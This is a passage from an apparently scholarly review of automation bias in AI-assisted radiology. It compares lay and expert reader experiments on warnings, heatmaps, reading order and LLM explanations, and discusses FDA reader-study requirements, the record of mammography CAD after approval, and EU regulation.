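The gains and losses from AI advice nearly cancelled out. In about a quarter of assessments, where the model predicted that AI would help, the advice moved the radiologists' probabilities 9.5 percentage points closer to the panel's verdict. In the rest, it moved them 3 to 4 points further away. AI helped most when it gave a disease a probability near zero and did harm when it gave an intermediate probability.

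In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, which included no mammograms, radiologists and lay people both put the chance of cancer far too high after a positive software verdict. Here, radiologists had an image and an opinion of their own, and they gave the software too little weight instead. A lay study that removes the image can therefore show the opposite error from the one made by people who would normally have the image.

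### Who benefits from AI

In the experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data by Yu and colleagues (2024), which found that neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

This can be compatible with the finding that experience protects against wrong advice, because the two studies on experience measured something narrower than overall benefit. In the aneurysm study, false marks misled the least experienced radiologists most easily, but correct marks also helped them the most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while the other groups were already close to the maximum. A beginner who gains more from right advice and loses more from wrong advice can still get the same overall benefit as a specialist.

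Chance can also make weak readers appear to benefit most. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of cases without AI will probably do better on a second reading, whether or not AI is available, and one who was lucky will probably do worse. A study that uses the same cases to measure skill and benefit will therefore find a link between them even if the software does nothing. To avoid this, researchers have to measure skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. This applies to any claim that software helps weak readers and harms strong ones, including the older claims about CAD.

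How well radiologists know their own limits may be a better predictor of who benefits from AI. According to Agarwal and colleagues, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), by Daniel Martin, finds that those with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gain more from AI. A radiologist who knows which readings are doubtful can take advice on those and ignore it on the rest. Students with a few minutes of practice have had little chance to learn this about themselves, so their average benefit is a poor guide to which radiologists will benefit.

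### Why these are not clinical error rates

The experiments support some lay findings more than others. Trained readers missed more cancers when the software missed them, and wrong suggestions made even very experienced radiologists more likely to give the wrong answer. The response to false marks depends much more on the reader. The sizes of these effects vary so widely between experiments that none of the lay figures could be used to estimate them.

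Figures for wrong advice are also easy to misread. In a 2026 study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of the cases that had them, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. This does not mean that AI will mislead radiologists about a third of their patients, because researchers decide how many cases in a test have wrong advice. The software was wrong on 47% of the cases in the NHS study and made false marks on half of the scans in the aneurysm study.

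The effect on a screening service depends on how often the software is wrong there. Suppose it misses 15% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. This lowers overall sensitivity by 4.8 points. If the software's marks raise sensitivity by 6 points for the other 85% of cancers, that adds 5.1 points, so the service finds slightly more cancers than it would without the software.

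A week after the NHS study appeared in *Radiology*, the journal published another in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. The contrast puzzled some radiologists in 2026. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the human reader explains the difference. The mix of cases could also explain it, since the fall to 39% applies only to cancers that the software missed.

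Clinicians who agree with a wrong AI answer may have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them (78%). That percentage overstates how often the AI misled them, because in 81 of the 93 they had already been wrong without it. They switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only 12 times. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one 477 times, though the AI may not have caused every change.

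Finally, these experiments measure the decisions of one reader at a time. The second reader in NHS screening may catch what the first one misses, but is less of a safeguard if both readers see the same software output and take an unmarked image as reassurance.

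## Checking whether safeguards tested on lay people work for radiologists

A hospital can't stop the software it buys from making mistakes, but it can choose what its radiologists learn about the software, when they see its output and what form the output takes. Experiments with lay people are a cheap way to compare these safeguards. For the comparison to be useful, the safeguards need to rank in the same order for radiologists as for lay people, but the size of their effects can differ.

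To test whether the safeguard design that works better for lay people also works better for radiologists, researchers would need to give both groups the same images with the same two designs. They have rarely done this, and have mostly tested the groups in separate experiments with different images, software and measures. If the designs rank differently in those experiments, the radiologists' training may not be the reason.

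### Warnings about the software

In the Warwick experiments, a mild warning made no difference to lay participants, and a strong one reduced some errors but not misses at 10% prevalence. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues tried to change radiologists' attitudes instead (*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 2023). Before reading any mammograms, three groups of radiologists each watched a different video, about what medical AI can do, its pitfalls, or both. A fourth group watched no video.

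All the radiologists then gave a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms, with a suggested category shown for each. They believed the suggestions came from a real AI system, but the researchers had written them and made 8 of the 30 wrong. The four groups did not differ significantly in their errors. Across the whole study, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

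This experiment included a neutral group, which the Warwick experiments lacked. But its negative video was about AI in general, whereas the strong warning at Warwick told people to ignore the boxes in front of them. The video is closer to Warwick's mild warning, which did not work on lay participants either. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues did not test a strong, specific warning, so their result does not show that radiologists would disregard one.

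The study could also have missed a real effect. It divided 92 radiologists among seven groups, four for the videos and three for a separate test of explanations, or about 13 per group. The main comparison counted all errors together. If the negative video made radiologists reject right and wrong suggestions alike, they would have avoided some errors and made others, and the total might hardly have changed.

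There is weak evidence that the positive video had some influence. Radiologists who had not watched it made 96% of the decisions to choose a lower category after seeing a correct suggestion. With seven groups of equal size, the six groups that did not watch it would make about 86% of these decisions by chance.

### Reading the image before seeing the output

Studies with lay participants give mixed results on when to show the AI's advice. Kunar found that delaying the box helped lay participants when it was in the wrong place and hurt them when it was correct. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) summarises three other experiments with lay participants. In one, people relied less on wrong advice if they answered first. In another, answering first improved overall performance only marginally, and in the third it made no difference.

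Fogliato and colleagues ran an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then change them. The table gives their accuracy on the findings that experts are most likely to agree on.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
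| Output shown with the image | 96% | 62% |
| Own answer first | 94% | 66% |

Answering before seeing the AI's advice reduced both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice, the same trade-off Kunar found. On these figures, it would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong about more than a third of the findings. That threshold is rough because the differences are small and come from few people, but with any software, the more accurate it is, the less a hospital gains by delaying its output.

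The delay did not slow the work. The median time per image was 139 seconds for those who answered first and 152 seconds for the others, a difference well within the uncertainty. But the radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues) cites a similar result from research on diagnostic software, where suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they came before the physician had a hypothesis but did little afterwards.

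Radiologists can still be swayed by AI advice after reading the images themselves. In the 2026 study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms and secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw the AI output first, and revised their answers towards it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they had already read the mammogram.

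These two rates are almost the same but measure different things. Some radiologists who agreed with the wrong advice in the first condition would have made the same mistake unaided, whereas the second rate is meant to count only changes from a right answer to a wrong one. The study therefore shows that AI advice can still influence radiologists after they have done a first reading, but not how much that reading protects them. Pesapane advises trainees to read before they open the AI output and calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but the Milan results are not good evidence that it works.

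The Milan radiologists may have changed their minds much more often than the veterinary radiologists because their type of answer allowed smaller changes. They could move a mammogram by one BI-RADS category, while a veterinary radiologist had to add or withdraw a finding.

Some software shows its output only on request. The Warwick participants requested an optional box on 34% of images and missed more cancers than when the box appeared automatically. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists had to click a button to see the suggestion, and they did so for 84% of the mammograms. If radiologists nearly always ask, an optional display is much less of a disadvantage for them than it was for lay participants. But the radiologists read only 15 mammograms, and most had never used such software, so curiosity may explain some of the clicks.

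### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software's answer. In the Milan study, radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases without heatmaps and 18% with them. The rate fell most among the two least experienced readers, from 42% to 20%, and fell from 30% to about 17% among the two most experienced.

The order of the readings makes this result less convincing. Every radiologist read the mammograms first without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps, at least a month apart. By the third reading, they had seen every case twice and had practised with the software. No group did a third reading without heatmaps, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The study's adjusted statistical model also gives a smaller reduction than the raw figures, equivalent to a fall from 36% to about 24%, and no adjustment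 can separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of reading the cases a third time.

The way the researchers created the wrong advice may also have made the heatmaps more useful. They changed the recommended category but appear to have kept the original model's heatmap. If the model correctly rated a lump as suspicious and the researchers lowered its category, the heatmap would still highlight the lump, and a radiologist could notice that it did not fit the advice. When real software makes an error, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis, so they are more likely to agree.

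Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues avoided the problem of order by randomly assigning radiologists to groups with and without heatmaps. Errors did not differ significantly between the groups. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where they could, so they did not overlook it. They opened another explanation, a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass, for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. However, these groups were as small as the video groups, and a senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by hand.

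### How pointing to an area can increase trust in wrong advice

In 2024 another team tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists and most of them still in training. Each physician judged eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Half the physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray.

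| | Box on the image | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time on advice, right | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on advice, wrong | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The box significantly improved accuracy when the advice was right. The researchers also calculated "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly gives an answer that matches the advice. The box increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong.

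This result and the Milan result can both be true, although they seem to conflict. The Milan study compared showing heatmaps with giving no explanation, while the 2024 study compared boxes with example images and had no group without an explanation. People might trust a box more than an example image and still make fewer mistakes with a box than with advice alone.

Simple trust also depends on speed. A physician who would have accepted the wrong advice anyway, but accepts it sooner because of the box, gets a higher trust score without making another mistake. This may explain most of the difference in trust scores, since accuracy with wrong advice did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Faster acceptance is still worrying, because a physician who decides sooner has less time to notice the error.

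The explanations also differed in how well they fitted the wrong advice. In the 2024 study, expert radiologists drew the boxes to support the advice even when it was wrong. A box could therefore make a mistake look better founded, while the Milan heatmaps may have exposed one. However, Pesapane warns trainees that a heatmap shows where the software found something, not why, and can make an error more convincing.

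Results from other studies of clinicians are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging, four of which linked explanations with greater trust. An overall increase in trust is not necessarily good, because a hospital should want radiologists to trust right advice more and wrong advice less.

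### Students and radiographers with the same explanations

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared student and qualified radiographers, and it comes closest to a proper test of ranking. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands, first without AI, then with a heatmap, and then with the AI's yes/no answer and percentage confidence. The table gives their accuracy at each stage.

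| | Students, diseased | Radiographers, diseased | Students, healthy | Radiographers, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 63.3% | 68.4% | 39.9% | 49.2% |
| After heatmap | 50.7% | 64.5% | 41.7% | 52.2% |
| After yes/no answer | 59.9% | 84.8% | 50.0% | 49.9% |

On diseased images, both groups did worse after the heatmap and better after the yes/no answer. The two explanations therefore ranked the same in both groups, although the heatmap harmed students about three times as much. By the end, however, the radiographers were much more accurate than they had been without AI, while the students were slightly less accurate. A hospital that relied on the students' results would reject software that helped its qualified staff find fractures.

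On healthy images, even the ranking of the two explanations changed. Students did better after the yes/no answer, while radiographers did better after the heatmap, but only by about two points, which could easily be chance.

Students also reported changing their minds more often than radiographers did, after 24% of heatmaps compared with 14%, and after 33% of yes/no answers compared with 19%. This fits the idea that people with less training are easier to influence in either direction.

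These figures have several weaknesses. Each participant received only three examinations, and the 84.8% comes from just 40 decisions. Everyone saw the heatmap before the yes/no answer, so the last row shows their combined effect. The software was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and nearly half the participants used a mobile phone. The students were training as radiographers, so they knew more about X-rays than the Warwick participants did about mammograms.

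### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in words. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats.

| Format | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnosis followed |
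|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| List of five diagnoses, with reasons | 65% | 2.5 points | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The second column uses the first diagnosis on the list, and the last column covers cases in which both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think that radiologists could check each step against what they knew, but that a list of five diagnoses made them less likely to consider a disease not on it.

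The formats also differed in how often the AI was right, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers. Part of the 12-point gain may therefore come from better advice rather than better presentation. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still did best. But when they kept only cases in which the three formats were all right or all wrong, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 96% with the list. This analysis leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, but it makes the ranking less certain.

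The last column is also less reliable than it looks. The step-by-step version was wrong on only four cases and the list on seven, so the radiologists were not rejecting the same mistakes with both.

Spitzer and colleagues did not include lay participants, and there are good reasons to expect the explanation formats to rank differently with them. A radiologist can check the scan for a bone lesion that an explanation mentions. A lay participant can't easily do this, and may accept the explanation because it is detailed. The format that best helps radiologists reject wrong advice could therefore be the one that most misleads lay participants.

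### Scores, uncertainty flags and selective messages

In the experiments with coloured dots, graded marks did slightly better than yes/no marks. The veterinary radiologists saw both kinds of output, a percentage for every finding and a red triangle if the percentage was 60 or more. If they had used only the percentage, they should have responded almost identically to findings rated 59% and 61%. But at the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points in the group that saw the AI output immediately, and by 11 in the group that answered first. Putting a percentage beside a yes/no mark therefore does not stop the mark from influencing radiologists.

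*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit from showing four radiologists heatmaps and the software's percentage certainty. Because the percentage appeared with a heatmap, the experiment cannot show whether percentages alone work better than yes/no marks. Every mammogram also contained a mass that the researchers had already located. Radiologists may well do better with graded marks, as the simulation of the dot task predicts, but neither study tests this directly.

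Software can also show when its output is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. For the uncertain cases, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement. Average sensitivity was 95% with this system, compared with 73% with standard AI and 62% unaided.

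Specificity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If sensitivity really rose that much without more false alarms, overall accuracy should have risen too, so the study was probably too small to show whether false alarms changed. Cancer was also very common in the test. About a third of the mammograms that unaided radiologists called negative were from women with cancer.

The closest lay result is less favourable. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that people made worse decisions when they knew more about the software. But a general statement about accuracy is different from advice about one image. A radiologist who knows that software is 90% accurate still doesn't know which 10% of its results to question, and flags on individual cases are meant to identify them.

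In the lay experiments, showing "Cancer Present" on suspicious images only worked best. None of the studies of radiologists above compares this with showing a message on every image. The software in the NHS study marked only suspicious areas, but readers found far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did unaided. Leaving the other images unmarked therefore does not prevent over-reliance in radiologists, but it might still be better than telling them that no cancer is present.

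### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose a heatmap points out abnormalities that students would otherwise miss in 20% of images and radiologists in 2%. If each group uses half of these hints correctly, the heatmap adds 10 percentage points to the students' accuracy and 1 point to the radiologists'. Suppose the colours also hide detail or distract the reader, which lowers both groups' accuracy by 3 points. Compared with plain advice, the students then gain 7 points and the radiologists lose 2, although the heatmap works in the same way for both.

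*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results. In the study, 25 radiologists and 44 other physicians each read 12 chest X-rays, three of them without AI. For the other nine, they saw a suggested diagnosis alone, with a heatmap, or with four retrieved images from other patients with that diagnosis. They could check the suggestion by comparing these images with the X-ray.

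When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists were correct about 65% of the time with retrieved images, 60% with the suggestion alone and 50% with a heatmap. The other physicians did almost equally well with heatmaps and retrieved images. A hospital that tested only the other physicians could therefore choose heatmaps, even though its radiologists would do worst with them.

These differences are easy to overinterpret. Each radiologist saw three X-rays per format, and the suggestion was right for about two of them, so each percentage comes from roughly 50 answers. The gap between 50% and 60% is about five answers. The other physicians also scored 20 percentage points higher than the radiologists with heatmaps. Training doesn't easily explain that result, which suggests that chance had a large influence.

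No format helped when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy was between 24% and 27% in all four conditions, including the one without AI. The physicians probably found these X-rays difficult even without AI, so the study provides little evidence that the wrong suggestions misled them or that retrieved images would have protected them.

The 2024 study of 220 physicians also conflicts with this ranking, since boxes on the image did better than an example from another patient. The reason may be the quality of the explanations. Expert radiologists drew the boxes, while an algorithm produced the heatmaps, and one typical example may be less useful for checking a diagnosis than four. "Pointing to an area" and "showing similar cases" are therefore categories too broad to rank, even when only physicians are studied.

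In the study of 220 physicians, the benefit of a box also depended on training and the software's stated confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with a box than with an example only if the software displayed high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it displayed low confidence. A designer who relied on the non-radiologists' results would show boxes with high-confidence advice, where they made no significant difference to radiologists, and omit them from low-confidence advice, where radiologists benefited from them.

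Retrieved images may also take extra time to use. In the same study, physicians spent about four seconds longer on the advice when it came with an example image. This delay is acceptable if comparing the images helps them catch a mistake, but a radiologist who already knows what the disease looks like may learn nothing from the comparison.

The table shows how well the evidence supports a choice of safeguard for radiologists. "Missing" means none of the experiments above tested the safeguard on that group.

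| Safeguard | Lay result | Expert result | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General or mild warning | No difference | No significant difference | Consistent, but the expert groups were small |
| Strong warning about specific software | Fewer errors in some conditions; no fewer misses at 10% prevalence | Missing | Unknown |
| Reading before seeing the output | Mixed; less harm from wrong advice and less benefit from right advice | Same trade-off in veterinary radiologists; wrong advice still changed many answers in Milan | The trade-off carries over; the better order depends on the software's accuracy |
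| Heatmaps | Missing for untrained people; student radiographers did worse on diseased images | Benefit, harm or no difference, depending on the study | No stable ranking |
| Step-by-step explanations from a language model | Missing | Best of three formats, possibly because the advice was more accurate | Unknown; could reverse |
| Graded scores | Slightly better than yes/no marks | No direct comparison; yes/no marks still had influence beside a percentage | Plausible but untested |
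| Messages on suspicious images only | Fewest misses with "Cancer Present" | Missing | Unknown |
| Retrieved comparison images | Missing | Best in one study; a single example did worse than a box in another | Unknown; ranking varies among physicians |
| Uncertainty flags | Missing; general information about the software made decisions worse | Higher sensitivity in one early study | Unknown; the groups received different information |

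## Reading what regulatory validation has and has not shown

Regulatory testing does not replace the lay experiments, although it is a common reason for dismissing them. In the United States, manufacturers must test only some diagnostic AI products on clinicians before selling them. Those tests measure whether clinicians do better with the product on average. They do not usually show what happens when the product is wrong, or whether a different display would do less harm, which are the questions the lay experiments address.

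### What the FDA requires for each type of product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including software. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that most medical AI reaches the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer must show the FDA that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate.

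The manufacturer must also meet conditions that depend on what the software does. The table summarises the regulations from eCFR, the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations, including *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

| Type of software | What the manufacturer must show | Reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Marking: draws attention to suspicious areas | Readers do better with it | Usual, but a comparison with an earlier device can sometimes replace it |
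| Diagnosis: describes how suspicious a lesion is | Readers do better with it | Needed in effect, though the rule does not name one |
| Marking and diagnosis combined | Readers do better with it, and the software is accurate by itself | Usual; test readers must match the intended users |
| Worklist triage: alerts clinicians to urgent images | Triage works, for example by shortening the time to review; the software's standalone performance | Not mentioned |

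A rule added to the Code in June 2025 requires test readers to match the software's intended users in clinical training, certification and years of experience. Under this rule, students could not serve as test readers, and a panel of breast specialists would not be enough for software that a company plans to sell to general radiologists.

Triage software has lighter requirements because it is supposed to leave ordinary reading unchanged. It is not allowed to mark a location on the image or remove a case from the queue. But a radiologist who gets no alert about a scan still learns something about it, as the Warwick students did when no recall message appeared. Those messages did not mark a location either. The 2024 lay experiments therefore most closely resemble triage software, the only type of product in the table that can reach the market without any test of how clinicians read with it.

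Manufacturers of marking software can also avoid a new reader study. In its 2022 guidance on products that mark chest X-rays or CT scans of the lungs or colon, the FDA says a manufacturer may be able to compare the new software directly with its predicate on the same images. The new software must find more abnormalities without making more false marks, make fewer false marks without finding fewer abnormalities, or perform better across its range of settings. Its marks must also fall in roughly the same places as the predicate's, because two equally accurate products can mark different structures and so affect readers differently. The FDA expects manufacturers to use this comparison mainly when updating their own products. It warns that in other cases standalone results may not be enough, since the reader is part of the diagnostic process.

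Human-factors testing separately checks whether people can operate a device without making dangerous mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a mark means. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA recommends participants who represent the intended users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Under this guidance, a company that sells to both radiologists and emergency physicians would need at least 15 of each and could not substitute students. A test of this size can reveal a confusing screen, but it is far too small to detect a change of a few percentage points in missed cancers.

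### How a reader study works

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) describes how to test marking software on readers. Its recommendations are not binding, but they set out what the agency expects.

Suppose a company collects 300 past mammograms, 100 of them from women with cancer, and recruits 20 radiologists. In a fully crossed design, every radiologist reads every case both with and without the software, which gives 12,000 readings. The analysis treats the radiologists and the cases as samples, because another 20 radiologists or another 300 women would give somewhat different results. Twenty radiologists from one clinic would be a poor sample, since they may all have learned to read mammograms the same way.

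If the software shows its marks during the first look at an image, the company would normally divide the readings between two sessions. In the first, each radiologist reads half the cases with AI and half without. In the second, at least four weeks later, each radiologist swaps the halves. The gap gives readers time to forget the images, and the swap stops practice from favouring either condition. The NHS study of automation bias and the enriched Swedish reader study both put all the AI readings second, so a company that followed the FDA's advice would have a better design in this respect.

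If the software is only meant to give a second opinion, radiologists can instead read each image unaided and then immediately see the software's marks. The FDA points out two problems with this arrangement. Radiologists get extra time on each case, which may help them even if the marks do not. They may also be careless on the first reading because they know help is coming, which would make the software look more useful than it is. One remedy is to end some cases after the unaided reading and tell radiologists which ones only when that reading is complete.

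The FDA recommends a measure based on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve as part of the main analysis. This curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible criterion. The area under it is the measure that researchers used in the coloured-dot experiments. An invented example with three cancers and four healthy cases, each rated from 0 to 100, shows how it works:

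| | Ratings of cancers | Ratings of healthy cases | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 70, 45, 40 | 60, 50, 20, 10 | 0.67 |
| With AI | 90, 80, 30 | 60, 50, 20, 10 | 0.83 |

There are 12 ways to pair a cancer with a healthy case. The cancer has the higher rating in 8 of the 12 pairs without AI, for an area under the curve of 0.67, and in 10 pairs with AI, for an area of 0.83. But suppose the radiologist recalls every woman whose case is rated above 35. Without AI, the radiologist finds all three cancers. With AI, the third cancer's rating falls to 30 and the radiologist misses it, even though the area under the curve has gone up.

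A buyer cannot tell from an improved area under the curve alone whether readers found more cancers when making an actual decision, such as whether to recall a patient. The FDA therefore also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity based on such decisions.

The agency acknowledges that high prevalence and the lack of consequences for patients can change how readers behave. An enriched reader study therefore shares some of the weaknesses of experiments with lay participants, although it tests clinicians on real cases and includes an unaided baseline.

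The FDA also recognises that readers' performance may depend on when the marks appear, how many there are, what they look like and what users know about the software. Lay experiments vary these features, but a manufacturer normally tests only the display it plans to sell, against reading without AI. The result may show that this display is better than none, but not whether it is better than a different one. Regulatory validation therefore seldom tests whether a ranking of displays from lay studies holds for clinicians.

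### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 women in a reader study have cancer and the AI flags 90 of the cancers. Without AI, readers find 75% of both the flagged and the unflagged cancers. With AI, they find 85% of the flagged cancers and 40% of the unflagged ones.

| | Number of cancers | Found unaided | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI | 90 | 67.5 | 76.5 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 7.5 | 4 |
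| Total | 100 | 75 | 80.5 |

Average sensitivity rises from 75% to 80.5%. If the increase is statistically significant and false alarms do not rise much, the tool passes. Yet readers miss nearly half of the unflagged cancers they would have found unaided. Their sensitivity for unflagged cancers falls by 35 percentage points, close to the 32-point drop in the NHS study.

Approving this tool could still be the right decision, because readers find 5.5 more cancers in every 100 with it. But readers can improve on average and still over-rely on the tool, so the improvement is no reason to dismiss the lay experiments.

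The hidden loss becomes more important when the software moves to a hospital where it works less well, perhaps because the scanners or patients are different. If s is the share of cancers that the AI flags, and readers respond as before, their sensitivity with AI is

85s + 40(1 − s)

If the software flags 90% of cancers (s = 0.9), readers find 80.5% of them. That figure falls to 75%, the same as unaided reading, when the software flags about 78%. If the software flagged only 70% of cancers at the new hospital, readers would find 71.5% of them, fewer than without AI. A buyer who knows only that average sensitivity rose by 5.5 points cannot calculate this threshold.

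The same formula supports the FDA's shortcut for updated software, at least for sensitivity. If an update raises the share of flagged cancers from 90% to 95%, and readers act on the new marks as well as they did on the old ones, they find at least 80.75% of all cancers even if they miss every unflagged one. Better software can therefore raise the number of cancers found while making readers more dependent on it. The support is weaker if the extra marks are on faint cancers that readers tend to dismiss.

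Reader studies for regulators are poorly suited to measuring the loss on unflagged cancers. Companies may add diseased or difficult cases, but the FDA advises against choosing cases based on how the software performed on them. This advice is sensible for estimating the average, because a company could otherwise fill the test with cases that its software gets right. But it also means that good software will miss few cancers in the test. In the example, all the evidence on over-reliance comes from ten cancers, however many radiologists read them. Taib and colleagues could measure the effect in the NHS study because they deliberately included more cancers that the software had missed.

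The agency recommends reporting results separately for groups of cases that may differ, such as small and large lesions or images from different scanners. Its examples do not include separating cases by whether the software was right. A manufacturer that has completed a reader study already has the data to do this, so a hospital could ask for readers' sensitivity, with and without AI, on the cancers the software missed. If the company refuses or has too few such cancers, the hospital at least knows that the study gives it little evidence about over-reliance.

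### What happened to CAD after approval

Computer-aided detection for mammography shows how much can go wrong between approval and practice. The FDA approved the first system in 1998. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began paying extra for its use in 2002, and by 2016 more than 92% of US digital mammography facilities had it.

Some of the early evidence showed what the software marked but not what radiologists would do with the marks. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. CAD marked 77% of the cancers that had been visible and suspicious enough to act on at the time. This suggested that CAD could prevent many misses if radiologists acted on the right marks and ignored the much larger number of wrong ones.

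Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 facilities, seven of which had started using CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies increased by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but not by a statistically significant amount.

In signal detection terms, these figures give a d' of about 2.1 both before and after CAD, while the criterion falls from 0.22 to 0.07. CAD seems to have made radiologists more willing to recall women without helping them tell cancer from healthy tissue. Fenton and colleagues calculated the area under the curve from the radiologists' full range of ratings and found that it fell from 0.92 to 0.87, so CAD may even have made them worse at telling the two apart. In the 2017 Warwick experiments, lay participants searching for several kinds of mass also raised more false alarms with software.

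A larger analysis by Fenton and colleagues (2011) covered more than 1.6 million mammograms. Specificity was again lower with CAD, and sensitivity was not clearly better. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied about 626,000 digital mammograms from a later period, when radiologists had more experience with the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with CAD.

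Weak software is one possible reason why CAD did not help in practice. Developers of traditional CAD had to define by hand the shapes and textures it looked for, whereas deep learning software finds useful patterns by itself (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). But weak software alone cannot explain the results, because radiologists' performance would have stayed the same if they had ignored a useless product. At the seven facilities in 2007 they recalled more healthy women, so something about the marks, or about the way facilities introduced them, had changed their decisions.

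The radiologists' behaviour is therefore part of the explanation. False marks may have led to unnecessary recalls, and unmarked areas may have reassured readers. Comparing the same 107 radiologists with and without CAD gives better evidence for the second idea than comparing different radiologists would, because it rules out the possibility that CAD users were weaker readers. However, nobody assigned mammograms to CAD at random. A radiologist may have used CAD at one clinic and read without it at another with different patients or equipment, so the lower sensitivity does not prove that CAD caused misses.

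Enriched tests could explain why CAD looked better before it went on sale, since a much larger share of its marks are correct when cancer is common. Enrichment can lead regulators to underestimate the harm from false marks, though it does not itself harm patients.

Deep learning has improved the software, but cancer is still rare and humans still do the reading. The failure of CAD is a reason to doubt claims based on standalone performance or enriched tests. It is weaker evidence against modern reader studies, which measure readers' decisions and must show an improvement. Trials of current AI are a better guide to whether the failure will be repeated.

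### European rules

In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark, and for most imaging AI an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer must have enough clinical evidence to show that the product is safe and performs as intended, and must keep collecting data after sale. The manufacturer must also reduce the risk of user error, taking into account the intended users' training and experience.

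Under EU guidance from 2020, a software manufacturer has to show that the output has a real connection with the disease, that the software produces this output accurately, and that the result is clinically relevant when people use the product as intended. The regulation does not specify a reader study for each type of imaging AI. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a CE mark alone whether anyone compared radiologists working with and without the product.

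The AI Act's requirement about awareness of automation bias will cover most imaging AI that needs a notified body, but it does not apply yet, so imaging AI on sale in 2026 has not had to meet it. The 2024 text set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest, and in December 2025 it proposed that the Act's high-risk requirements should no longer cover medical devices directly.

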